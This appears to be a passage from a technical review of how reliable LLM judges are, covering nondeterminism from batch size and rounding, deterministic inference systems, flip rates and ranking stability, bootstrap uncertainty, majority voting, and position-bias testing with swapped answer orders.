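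Batch size affects the order of additions because the software divides the work differently to keep the whole chip busy. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processing units and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone in its batch, the software splits the sum between the units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four requests, each unit can take whole requests, so one unit adds all four numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

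Because of rounding, adding numbers in pairs and adding them from left to right can give different results. For example, the exact sum of 1e20, 0.1, −1e20 and 0.1 is 0.2. Adding them in pairs gives 1e20 and −1e20, which cancel to 0. Adding them from left to right gives 1e20, then 0, then 0.1. The numbers inside a language model are much closer in size, so the differences are tiny.

A tiny difference usually doesn't change which token the judge picks, because one token scores clearly higher than the rest. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the judge has written "GRADE:" and the scores for the next token are 20.250 for C (correct) and 20.125 for I (incorrect). If a different batch size lowers the score for C by 0.125 and raises the score for I by the same amount, the grade changes from correct to incorrect.

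The near-tie can also come much earlier, in the judge's reasoning. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so if the judge writes "however" instead of "and", the rest of the explanation may change. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes a test in which Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and 8 another. According to the forum summary, the test produced 80 different texts.

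In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its answers with each request alone in its batch, then sent the requests again to a busy server. In most cases the two versions agreed for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest soon diverged. This suggests that a judge that writes long explanations is more likely to change its wording between runs, though not necessarily its verdict, than one that returns only a grade.

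*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of server load on final answers. Two models received 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, first 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama 3.1 70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so nobody would have noticed the changed answers from the scores alone. The experiment shows that a busier server is enough to change individual results, but the models were solving problems rather than grading, so the figures don't predict how many verdicts a judge would change.

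Batch size may not be the only cause of changed verdicts in a hosted service. Ayyagari notes that providers may also spread requests over different generations of hardware, and that some models pass each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Which ones a model uses can depend on the other requests in the batch. Ayyagari measured the changes in verdicts but did not establish which mechanism caused them.

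### Making the calculations repeatable

The simplest solution is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of the chip's capacity. In September 2025 Thinking Machines instead published *batch-invariant* kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one type of calculation on the chip, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to the forum summary, when the company repeated its test with these kernels, it got one text instead of 80 different ones.

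LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on this work to offer a deterministic mode. vLLM, a similar program, has a batch-invariant mode. To use either mode, evaluators have to run the model on their own servers or on rented ones they control.

These modes are slow because the fastest way to divide up the work depends on the batch size, and batch-invariant kernels can't change how they divide it. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode on large sets of requests. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% for vLLM. Three systems from 2026 try to reduce this slowdown in different ways.

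**LLM-42**, by Gond and colleagues, checks the output after writing it. The server writes a few dozen tokens at full speed, with whatever batch size it has at the time. It then recalculates them in a group of fixed size, so that the order of additions in the check is always the same. If the two versions agree, the server keeps all the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps those before the first difference, takes the next token from the check and continues. Even when every request needed checking, the server rewrote at most 11% of the tokens.

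The main advantage is that only requests that need to be repeatable go through this check. In one test, a server handled eleven requests, only one of which had to be deterministic. Normal SGLang produced 931 tokens per second and LLM-42 produced 911. SGLang's deterministic mode, which slowed down all eleven requests, produced 415.

**CoRun**, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant. The server processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of a fixed size, such as 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. CoRun can use the standard kernels because most of them treat every place in the batch alike as long as the size is fixed. It processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though usually fewer than standard vLLM.

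The method suits large grading jobs. With 1,000 answers to grade, most places in the batch are full until near the end. For a single request, the dummy work can make it slower than the batch-invariant mode. Zhao and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument and a test of 32 prompts on each of three models. The test covered at most 8 tokens per prompt, and real differences often appear only after hundreds. But it also compared the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens, which can reveal rounding differences before they change any words.

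**Detent**, by Xin and colleagues, fixes the choice of kernel. Serving programs normally have several kernels for the same calculation and pick one according to the current batch. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but switching between them can change the result. Detent finds the few values that determine the choice, sets them before the work begins, and tunes them for the expected workload. The average wait for each token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM.

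These tuned values belong in the judgement record. Detent gave identical outputs whether it processed 64 problems at a time or all of them at once, but tuning it for 8 at a time changed the order in which it added numbers, which could produce different text. An evaluator who retunes the system between two gradings may therefore get different verdicts.

| Method | Measured speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
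| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% fewer tokens per second | Standard SGLang |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second | Standard vLLM |
| LLM-42, with 1 of 11 requests deterministic | About 2% fewer tokens per second | Standard SGLang |
| CoRun | 15–324% more tokens per second | vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the wait per token | Standard SGLang and vLLM |

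These rows come from different models, chips and software versions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The baselines also change quickly. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on the newer version they used as on the one LLM-42 was built on, so the slowdown LLM-42 was meant to avoid has already shrunk.

Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42. When every request had to be deterministic, as in a grading job, LLM-42 users typically waited about four to five times as long for a complete answer as Detent users. LLM-42 was slightly faster only for large sets of long documents with few deterministic requests. The comparison comes from Detent's developers, but they checked that their adapted copy of LLM-42 performed about as well as the original.

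### Where the deterministic modes still fail

A fixed order of additions across batch sizes does not cover everything that can vary on a server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two different programs for the attention calculation (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones). They changed four things:

- which requests shared a batch
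- whether the server read a long prompt in one piece or several
- whether it read a piece of text as part of the prompt or wrote it token by token
- whether it reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning

After each change, they checked whether the scores for the next token were identical to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. The fourth, an SGLang configuration, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and writing the same text. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category. For example, none of the 90 comparisons matched when vLLM read a prompt in pieces of different sizes.

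Reusing stored calculations is especially relevant to judges because every grading prompt may begin with the same instructions and rubric. The server can calculate that part once and reuse it for the other answers, but the first answer would then go through a slightly different calculation from the rest. With Gemma, between 1 and 5 of the 14 comparisons of this type failed, depending on the configuration. An evaluator who needs exact repetition could turn this reuse off, though that would slow grading somewhat.

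The mismatches are in scores, not verdicts, and most would matter only if two tokens were nearly tied. Qin and colleagues also say the mismatches need not be bugs, since the developers may never have meant the modes to cover all these situations. Xin and colleagues found no effect of batch size in either program's deterministic mode on the two larger models they tested. However, they found that at temperatures above zero, SGLang's seeded outputs changed when another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens. Evaluators therefore have to test the actual model and configuration, ideally with the grading prompts, rather than rely on the name of the mode.

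Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the team used a computer to prove much of its design correct. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. Its guarantee holds only if the model, number format, software and hardware stay the same. CoRun and Detent have similar limits, so an archived judge may give different verdicts on a new type of chip.

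Exact repeatability can also hide a borderline case. Suppose a student's answer is so close to the line between pass and fail that rounding decides the verdict. A deterministic judge might pass it every time on one type of chip and fail it every time on another. Rerunning the judge on either chip would suggest that the verdict was not in doubt. To find such answers, evaluators would have to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the seed at a temperature above zero, and see whether the verdict changes.

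### What users of a hosted judge can get

| What should stay the same | Hosted judge | Open-weight judge on the evaluator's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A snapshot, if the provider offers one, until it closes | A permanent copy |
| Prompt and output format | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature and seed | Only if the service accepts them | Yes |
| Batch size and order of additions | Normally no control | Yes, with a suitable system |
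| Hardware and software | Normally no control | Yes, as long as the equipment lasts |

Users of a hosted judge can keep the input the same and, for a limited time, the model version, but they can't keep the calculations the same. They can still detect some changes, for example by grading the same 50 answers twice in a row at the start of the job and once more at the end. If many more verdicts change between the start and the end than between the first two gradings, the provider may have changed something, even if the reported version is the same.

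Hosted services can also make a judge seem more stable than it is, because a service that receives the same request twice may return a stored response instead of running the judge again. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this. Some verdicts changed, so the service can't have returned stored responses every time, but it may have done so occasionally, and the true rate of changes could then be higher than the measured one. Adding a random code to each prompt would force the service to run the judge again, but the inputs would no longer be identical, as with the codes that Inspect adds. Evaluators could run a small sample with and without the random codes to see whether the rate of changes differs.

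They usually can't find out whether a particular verdict changed because of the batch size, the hardware or something else inside the service. But they don't need to know the cause to measure how often verdicts change.

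## How often a judge contradicts itself, and what that does to rankings

Evaluators can measure how often a judge's verdict changes by running the judge several times on the same input. Studies usually call the result a "flip rate", but they use that term for different quantities. Suppose a judge passes a certain answer 90% of the time.

- The *minority share* is the fraction of verdicts that differ from the most common one. Here 10% of the verdicts are fails, so the minority share is 10%.
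- The *rerun disagreement rate* is the chance that two runs give different verdicts. The first run may pass the answer and the second fail it (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%), or the other way round (another 9%), so the rate is 18%.

If the judge passes an answer with probability p, the rerun disagreement rate is 2p(1−p). This rate is almost twice the minority share when verdicts are very stable, and both reach 50% when the judge is equally likely to pass or fail the answer. If the judge can also declare a tie, both can reach 67%.

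The two main studies define flip rate differently. Ayyagari's is the rerun disagreement rate, and Yagubyan's is the minority share, which averaged 13.6%. Converting minority share to rerun disagreement has to be done question by question, because the formula doesn't work on averages. For example, two questions with minority shares of 0% and 50% have rerun disagreement rates of 0% and 50%, which average 25%, but applying the formula to their average minority share gives 37.5%. Applying it to Yagubyan's 13.6% average gives 23.5%, which is wrong for the same reason. Converting each of the 29 questions that Yagubyan lists gives an average of about 18% for each of the two judges. Yagubyan writes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun, but the true figure is between one in six and one in five.

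In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) count how often a judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places. Even the best judges they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. This figure combines the effect of answer order with chance, so it can't be converted into a rate of how often the judges would change their verdicts if given the same prompt again.

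### Ten runs with the same input

Ayyagari had four judges grade ten models from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families on three benchmarks, repeating each judgment ten times at temperature zero. Each model wrote its answers once, so any change between runs came from the judging. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed opponent and returned A, B or "tie". The ten runs of one comparison form 45 pairs, and the flip rate is the share of these pairs that disagree, averaged over all comparisons. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as one from a win to a loss.

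On MT-Bench, the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. The flip rate there is how often two runs give different results (win, loss or tie) for the same two models on a question.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (first turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
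| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% |

On the two benchmarks with direct comparisons, the judges' self-contradiction rates range from 0.13% to nearly 10%. Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about 40 times as often as Haiku. All four judges ran on the same cloud platform, but if the platform returned stored responses more often for Haiku, Haiku would look more consistent than it is.

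Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, which gives the overall disagreement rate of 4.9%. For every judge, between 34% and 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed on the comparisons where its verdict changed. The judges differed mainly in how many such comparisons they had. More runs give a judge more chances to change its verdict, so the number of such comparisons can only be compared between studies with the same number of runs.

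These judges are all older models, and newer ones may be more or less stable. An earlier study, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), found a similar range. It had 11 judges decide which of two answers was safer, then repeated the test at temperature zero. Between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

### Why the scores move less than the verdicts

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, the models' overall win rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points between runs, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows this in more detail. A fixed snapshot of GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4.1 mini's answers against o3-mini's on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, three times at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the verdicts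 changed between win, loss and tie. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

The 21.2% is a rerun disagreement rate, but it isn't directly comparable with Ayyagari's 5%. Yorke's judge scored each pair in both orders on a five-point scale, and the average of the two verdicts decided the winner, so a slight change in either verdict could turn a tie into a win. Outcomes changed most often in close comparisons. When a separate run had found an exact tie, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when that run had found a strong preference.

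Changes in individual verdicts can still affect a ranking if the models are close together. In Ayyagari's study, every judge put the same model first in all ten of its runs. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and the top five also contained the same models every time. The results for the Claude judges on Arena-Hard were less stable:

- With Sonnet 4.5, the top three changed between 51% and 62% of the pairs of runs, depending on how exact ties are broken.
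- With Sonnet 4.6, the top three stayed the same but the top five changed in 53% of the pairs.
- With Haiku, the top five changed in 36% to 56% of the pairs, even though only 0.13% of its verdicts flipped.

Under Haiku, two models were almost tied for fifth place, and exactly tied in three of the ten runs, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. A ranking can therefore change at a low flip rate or stay stable at a higher one.

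Yorke found the same problem on a longer leaderboard. In the three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models, because several of its neighbours were within about two points of it. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as a few broad tiers.

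### Chance or the order of the answers?

Yagubyan ran far more repetitions on far fewer questions. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each judged a pair of answers for each of 29 tasks, repeating every comparison 50 times at the default temperature of 1. The minority share averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. For each judge, the share exceeded 20% on eight tasks, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1 mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave only 44% of the time.

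At temperature zero, with ten runs per task, the average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. With two possible verdicts, the rerun disagreement rate is between one and two times the minority share, so these averages correspond to disagreement rates of roughly 3–6% and 8–16%, which overlap with the rates Ayyagari found. The full 13.6% is higher partly because of the temperature and partly because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality.

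Some of the flips may come from the judge preferring one position rather than from chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers from run to run. If a judge always picked the first answer, shuffling would make each answer win about half the time, so the minority share would be close to 50%. GPT-4.1 mini reached 50% on one task at temperature zero, which could be due to a strong position preference or to chance.

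It's also unclear what the recorded verdicts mean, because Yagubyan describes answer A in one place as the one GPT-4o mini wrote and in another as the one the judge saw first. Both can't be true when the order is shuffled. If A always means GPT-4o mini's answer, a preference for one position adds flips when the order changes. If A means the first answer shown, a steady preference for one answer adds flips, because that answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. On average, shuffling can only raise the measured flip rate, so the true rate of chance variation is at most the published rate. Calculating the rate separately for each order would show how much lower it is.

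Ayyagari avoided this problem by always showing the fixed opponent's answer first. But a judge that prefers one position would raise or lower every model's win rate in all ten runs. Evaluators can avoid both problems by running each order several times and measuring chance variation only between runs with the same order.

Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45% of the variation in scores came from repeated scoring of the same answer, and the rest came from differences between answers. A single score was uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. The average gap between the two answers to a task was much smaller, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

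The 45% depends on the answers as well as the judges. Nearly all the answers scored around 9, so the judges had little real difference to detect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested judges on student essays chosen to cover a wide range of scores. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a single scoring. The wide range helped them, so neither result would hold for answers with a different spread of quality.

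### Too few questions

Chance variation in the judge is only one reason why two neighbouring models might swap places. Another is that a benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different 500 might have favoured the other model. Ayyagari measured both effects with a *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. For each pair of neighbours, it works like this:

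1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500 on the benchmark. The same question can come up more than once, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, pick one of the judge's ten runs at random.
3. Recalculate the scores of both models.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times and count how often the higher-ranked model is still ahead.

Ayyagari treats the order of two models as unresolved if the leading model stays ahead less than 95% of the time. Both models get the same drawn questions and face the same opponent. Calculating a separate margin of error for each would ignore this and make too many pairs look tied.

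Ayyagari repeated the bootstrap in two other ways to separate the two effects. One version draws new questions but averages the ten runs, as if the judge had no chance variation. The other keeps the original questions and draws only the runs. The ten models form nine pairs of neighbours, and the table shows how many of those pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard.

| Judge | Only the questions vary | Only the runs vary | Both vary |
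|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The limited number of questions explains nearly all the unresolved pairs. Adding the judge's variation increased the count by one for Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for the others. On AlpacaEval 2, which has more questions, two to four of the nine pairs were unresolved, and the judge's variation added none. So a deterministic judge would leave almost as many neighbouring pairs unresolved. The counts depend on which ten models are on the leaderboard, since models of very different strength would be easier to separate.

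Differences between questions add more variance to a model's results than the judge's chance variation does. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, there are no ties, and the judge's rerun disagreement rate is 5%. The variance of a single win-or-loss result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The judge's chance variation contributes half the rerun disagreement rate, or 0.025, and differences between questions contribute the remaining 0.215.

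- With one run per question, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.24/500), or 2.2 percentage points.
- With five runs per question, it is √((0.215 + 0.025/5)/500), or 2.1 points.
- With one run on each of 2,500 questions, it is √(0.24/2,500), or 1.0 point.

The second and third options need the same number of verdicts, but new questions reduce the error much more. They take more work to prepare, though, because somebody has to write them and the models have to answer them.

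Whether this error matters depends on what the score is supposed to show. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing a model for their own work usually cares about generalized accuracy, because they will ask it questions that aren't in the benchmark.

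Keller and colleagues recommend estimating it with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The statistical model treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, which makes it possible to estimate how much scores would vary with other questions. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method gave accuracy figures similar to plain averages but with smaller margins of error. The smaller margins depend on extra assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed, so evaluators need to check that these assumptions fit the data.

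The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results differed more between questions. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies, so repeating each question is more useful there. Keller and colleagues studied language models answering questions, but evaluators could add terms for the judge and the run to the same kind of statistical model.

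### When judges disagree with each other

Changing the judge usually changes more verdicts than running the same one again. Yorke found a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1. The kappa was 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed the outcome on 38% of the prompts but moved the overall score by 0.18 points. Yagubyan's two judges, both from OpenAI, had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 tasks.

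Ayyagari compared whole rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of model pairs that the two judges rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (45 for ten models). Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

| Judges compared on Arena-Hard | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | About 3 |
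| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | About 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | About 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | About 13 |

For comparison, rankings from two runs of the same judge had an average tau between 0.90 and 0.98. Gemini's ranking differed most from those of the two Sonnet judges, but which company made each judge doesn't fully explain the pattern. Haiku's ranking was closer to Gemini's than to Sonnet 4.6's, even though Haiku and Sonnet come from the same company. With only ten models, the tau of 0.42 is too uncertain to rule out that the two rankings are unrelated.

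The judges may have disagreed on Arena-Hard partly because a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers Ayyagari collected, and some judges may penalise unfinished answers more than others do. On AlpacaEval 2, where answers were hardly ever cut off, the judges agreed much more closely, with a tau between 0.87 and 0.96.

Ayyagari also listed 15 results that people would expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Under a looser test, which requires a result to hold in only a majority of each judge's runs, ten held.

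The failures had different causes. Llama 4 Maverick beat the older Llama 3.3 70B in only six of Gemini's ten runs, because their win rates were almost equal (39.6% and 39.3%). In another case, Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B, and it did so in every run, so rerunning it would not have revealed the disagreement. Gemini may favour its own answers, or it may treat the unfinished answers differently.

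### What a majority vote can fix

If a verdict varies by chance, evaluators can run the judge several times and take the majority. If the runs are independent and the judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, the majority of five runs will match that verdict 99.1% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that all five runs give it (59.0%), exactly four do (32.8%), and exactly three do (7.3%). The majority is much less reliable when the judge's verdicts are more evenly split.

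| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | >99% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs works best when the judge is already fairly consistent. If an answer has a 60% chance of passing on each run, two single runs disagree 48% of the time, and two separate five-vote majorities still disagree 43% of the time. It would take about 65 votes for the majority to pass that answer 95% of the time.

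Yagubyan's data show the same pattern. On average, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three runs was enough to reach 90%, and eleven were enough to reach 95%. But on the 15 less stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes didn't reach 95%. An evaluator who chose eleven votes per task based on the average would waste most of them on easy tasks and have too few on hard ones.

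The majority verdict can also be wrong. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from it incorrect, but no human graded these answers. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer 90% of the time, a majority vote of five will fail it 99% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that its judges consistently scored essays too high or too low, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

Majority votes also don't show how close a decision was, so evaluators should publish the number of passes alongside the majority, and could send split decisions to a human grader. For a model's overall score, averaging all the runs is better than taking a majority on each question, because the average keeps the information about close cases.

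### Are five runs and two judges enough?

Ayyagari proposes that every published leaderboard use at least five runs per judge and at least two judges from different families. Ayyagari also proposes publishing the verdicts from each run and treating adjacent entries as tied if a bootstrap can't separate them.

Five runs are enough to measure how stable a judge is overall, because they give ten pairs of runs per question, or 5,000 pairs on a benchmark of 500 questions. They are much less informative about any single answer. If a judge passes an answer 90% of the time, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, so the verdicts can easily be unanimous even though the judge is inconsistent on that answer.

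Collecting five times as many verdicts costs little compared with training a model, but the expense is not small for a team that grades thousands of answers every day. To limit it, a team can run the judge five times on everything and add 20 or more runs only where the verdicts split. Gemini's verdicts changed at least once in ten runs on only about an eighth of the Arena-Hard comparisons, so the additional runs would cover a small part of the benchmark.

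Repeat runs are also necessary for measuring the effect of any deliberate change. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of the outcomes changed. But rerunning the judge with the original instructions also changed the outcomes on 21.2% of prompts, and rerunning it with the new instructions changed 19.3%. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves an effect of 6.7 percentage points, about a quarter of what it would have appeared to be without the repeat runs.

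Consistency across repeat runs is not enough reason to choose a judge. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, the rerun disagreement rate fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But the judge's tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score dropped by about four points. The study had no human verdicts to show which version was more accurate.

There is a stronger case for adding a second judge than for adding many more runs, because a second judge can reveal steady disagreements that no number of reruns would show. However, neither a second judge nor a larger panel can show which judge is right, and the judges may share the same mistake. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges, partly by choosing models with opposite biases. It was harder to mislead than most single judges, but an irrelevant apology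 at the start of an answer could still lead the panel to judge that answer safer.

The best numbers of runs and judges depend on the task, and evaluators can estimate them with *generalizability theory*, a method developed for testing people. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to apply it to LLM judges. Evaluators first have several judge models grade the same answers several times with each of several prompts. They then estimate how much of the variation comes from the prompts, the models, the runs and their combinations, and calculate how reliable the average score would be with more prompts, models or runs. If most of the variation comes from differences between judge models, a third judge will help more than ten more runs. Evaluators still have to decide which prompts and judges they would accept as equally good, because the calculation only covers those.

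## Testing for favouritism with swapped orders and human labels

Rerunning the same prompt won't reveal a judge's consistent preference for the first answer, longer answers or its own writing, so an auditor has to change something in the prompt. If the evaluators stored the answers, the easiest thing to change is the order of the two answers in a pairwise comparison. Swapping them doesn't change which answer is better, so if the verdict changes, the judge was wrong in at least one order.

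### The order-swap test

The auditor sends the judge two prompts that are identical except that one puts answer X first and the other puts answer Y first. The two verdicts can combine in five ways.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Result |
|---|---|
| X both times, or Y both times | Consistent win |
| The first answer both times | Order-driven win, favouring the first position |
| The second answer both times | Order-driven win, favouring the second position |
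| A tie both times | Consistent tie |
| A tie once and a winner once | Partial disagreement |

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models wrote the summaries, which gave 1,200 pairs, and four judges compared each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, between 24% and 53% of the wins depended on the order of the summaries, with the share varying by judge and prompt layout.

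The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times for 52% of the pairs and the second both times for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. An auditor has to run the test with the evaluators' own prompt, because a different layout can reverse the preference.

### Order or chance?

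A verdict can also change between the two orders by chance. If a judge prefers answer X 80% of the time in either order, two runs will disagree 32% of the time, whether or not the auditor swaps the answers.

The auditor has to run each order at least twice to separate the two effects. Let p₁ be the chance that the judge prefers X when X comes first, and p₂ the chance when X comes second.

- Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability p₁(1−p₂) + p₂(1−p₁).
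- Two runs in the same order disagree with probability p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂), averaged over the two orders.
- Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p₁−p₂)².

The difference is 0 if the order has no effect and 1 if the judge always picks the same position. This comparison is possible because Zarei and colleagues repeated part of their test three times with identical prompts.

| Judge (article last, no ties allowed) | Disagreement in the same order | Disagreement in opposite orders |
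|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's changes come from the order. For GPT-OSS-120b, more than half could be chance. Its order-driven wins were split almost evenly between the first position (11% of pairs) and the second (12%), as chance alone would produce.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's study, showed a strong position bias in *BayesJudge* (2026). That paper lists 908 pairs of news summaries for which Haiku's verdicts in the two orders were inconsistent. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. Ayyagari checked the effect of order only when comparing two models of clearly different quality, so a similar bias could have gone unnoticed.

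Some auditors test for position bias by showing the judge two identical answers, but this can miss the problem because identical answers are easy to recognise as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 such pairs and concluded that position bias is now negligible. However, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4o mini showed almost no position preference between identical answers, but when the answers came from different models, their order shifted the win rate by 23 percentage points.

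The effect of order can also vary by language. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) had a small Qwen 2.5 judge compare good answers with deliberately damaged copies, using 100 pairs in each language. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 67% of the Hindi pairs but only 48% of the Swahili pairs. KC ran each order once, so some of the inconsistency may be due to chance.

### How well the remedies work

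The simplest remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Neither system then gains from its position, but if the judge always picks the first answer, the results still don't show which system is better.

Averaging over different orders helps most when the bias is strong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that grade one answer at a time by choosing from a list of possible scores, and found that they tended to favour scores in certain places on the list. Compared with ten runs in a fixed order, ten runs with the list in rotating orders brought the scores closer to human ones in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the most biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as rotation.

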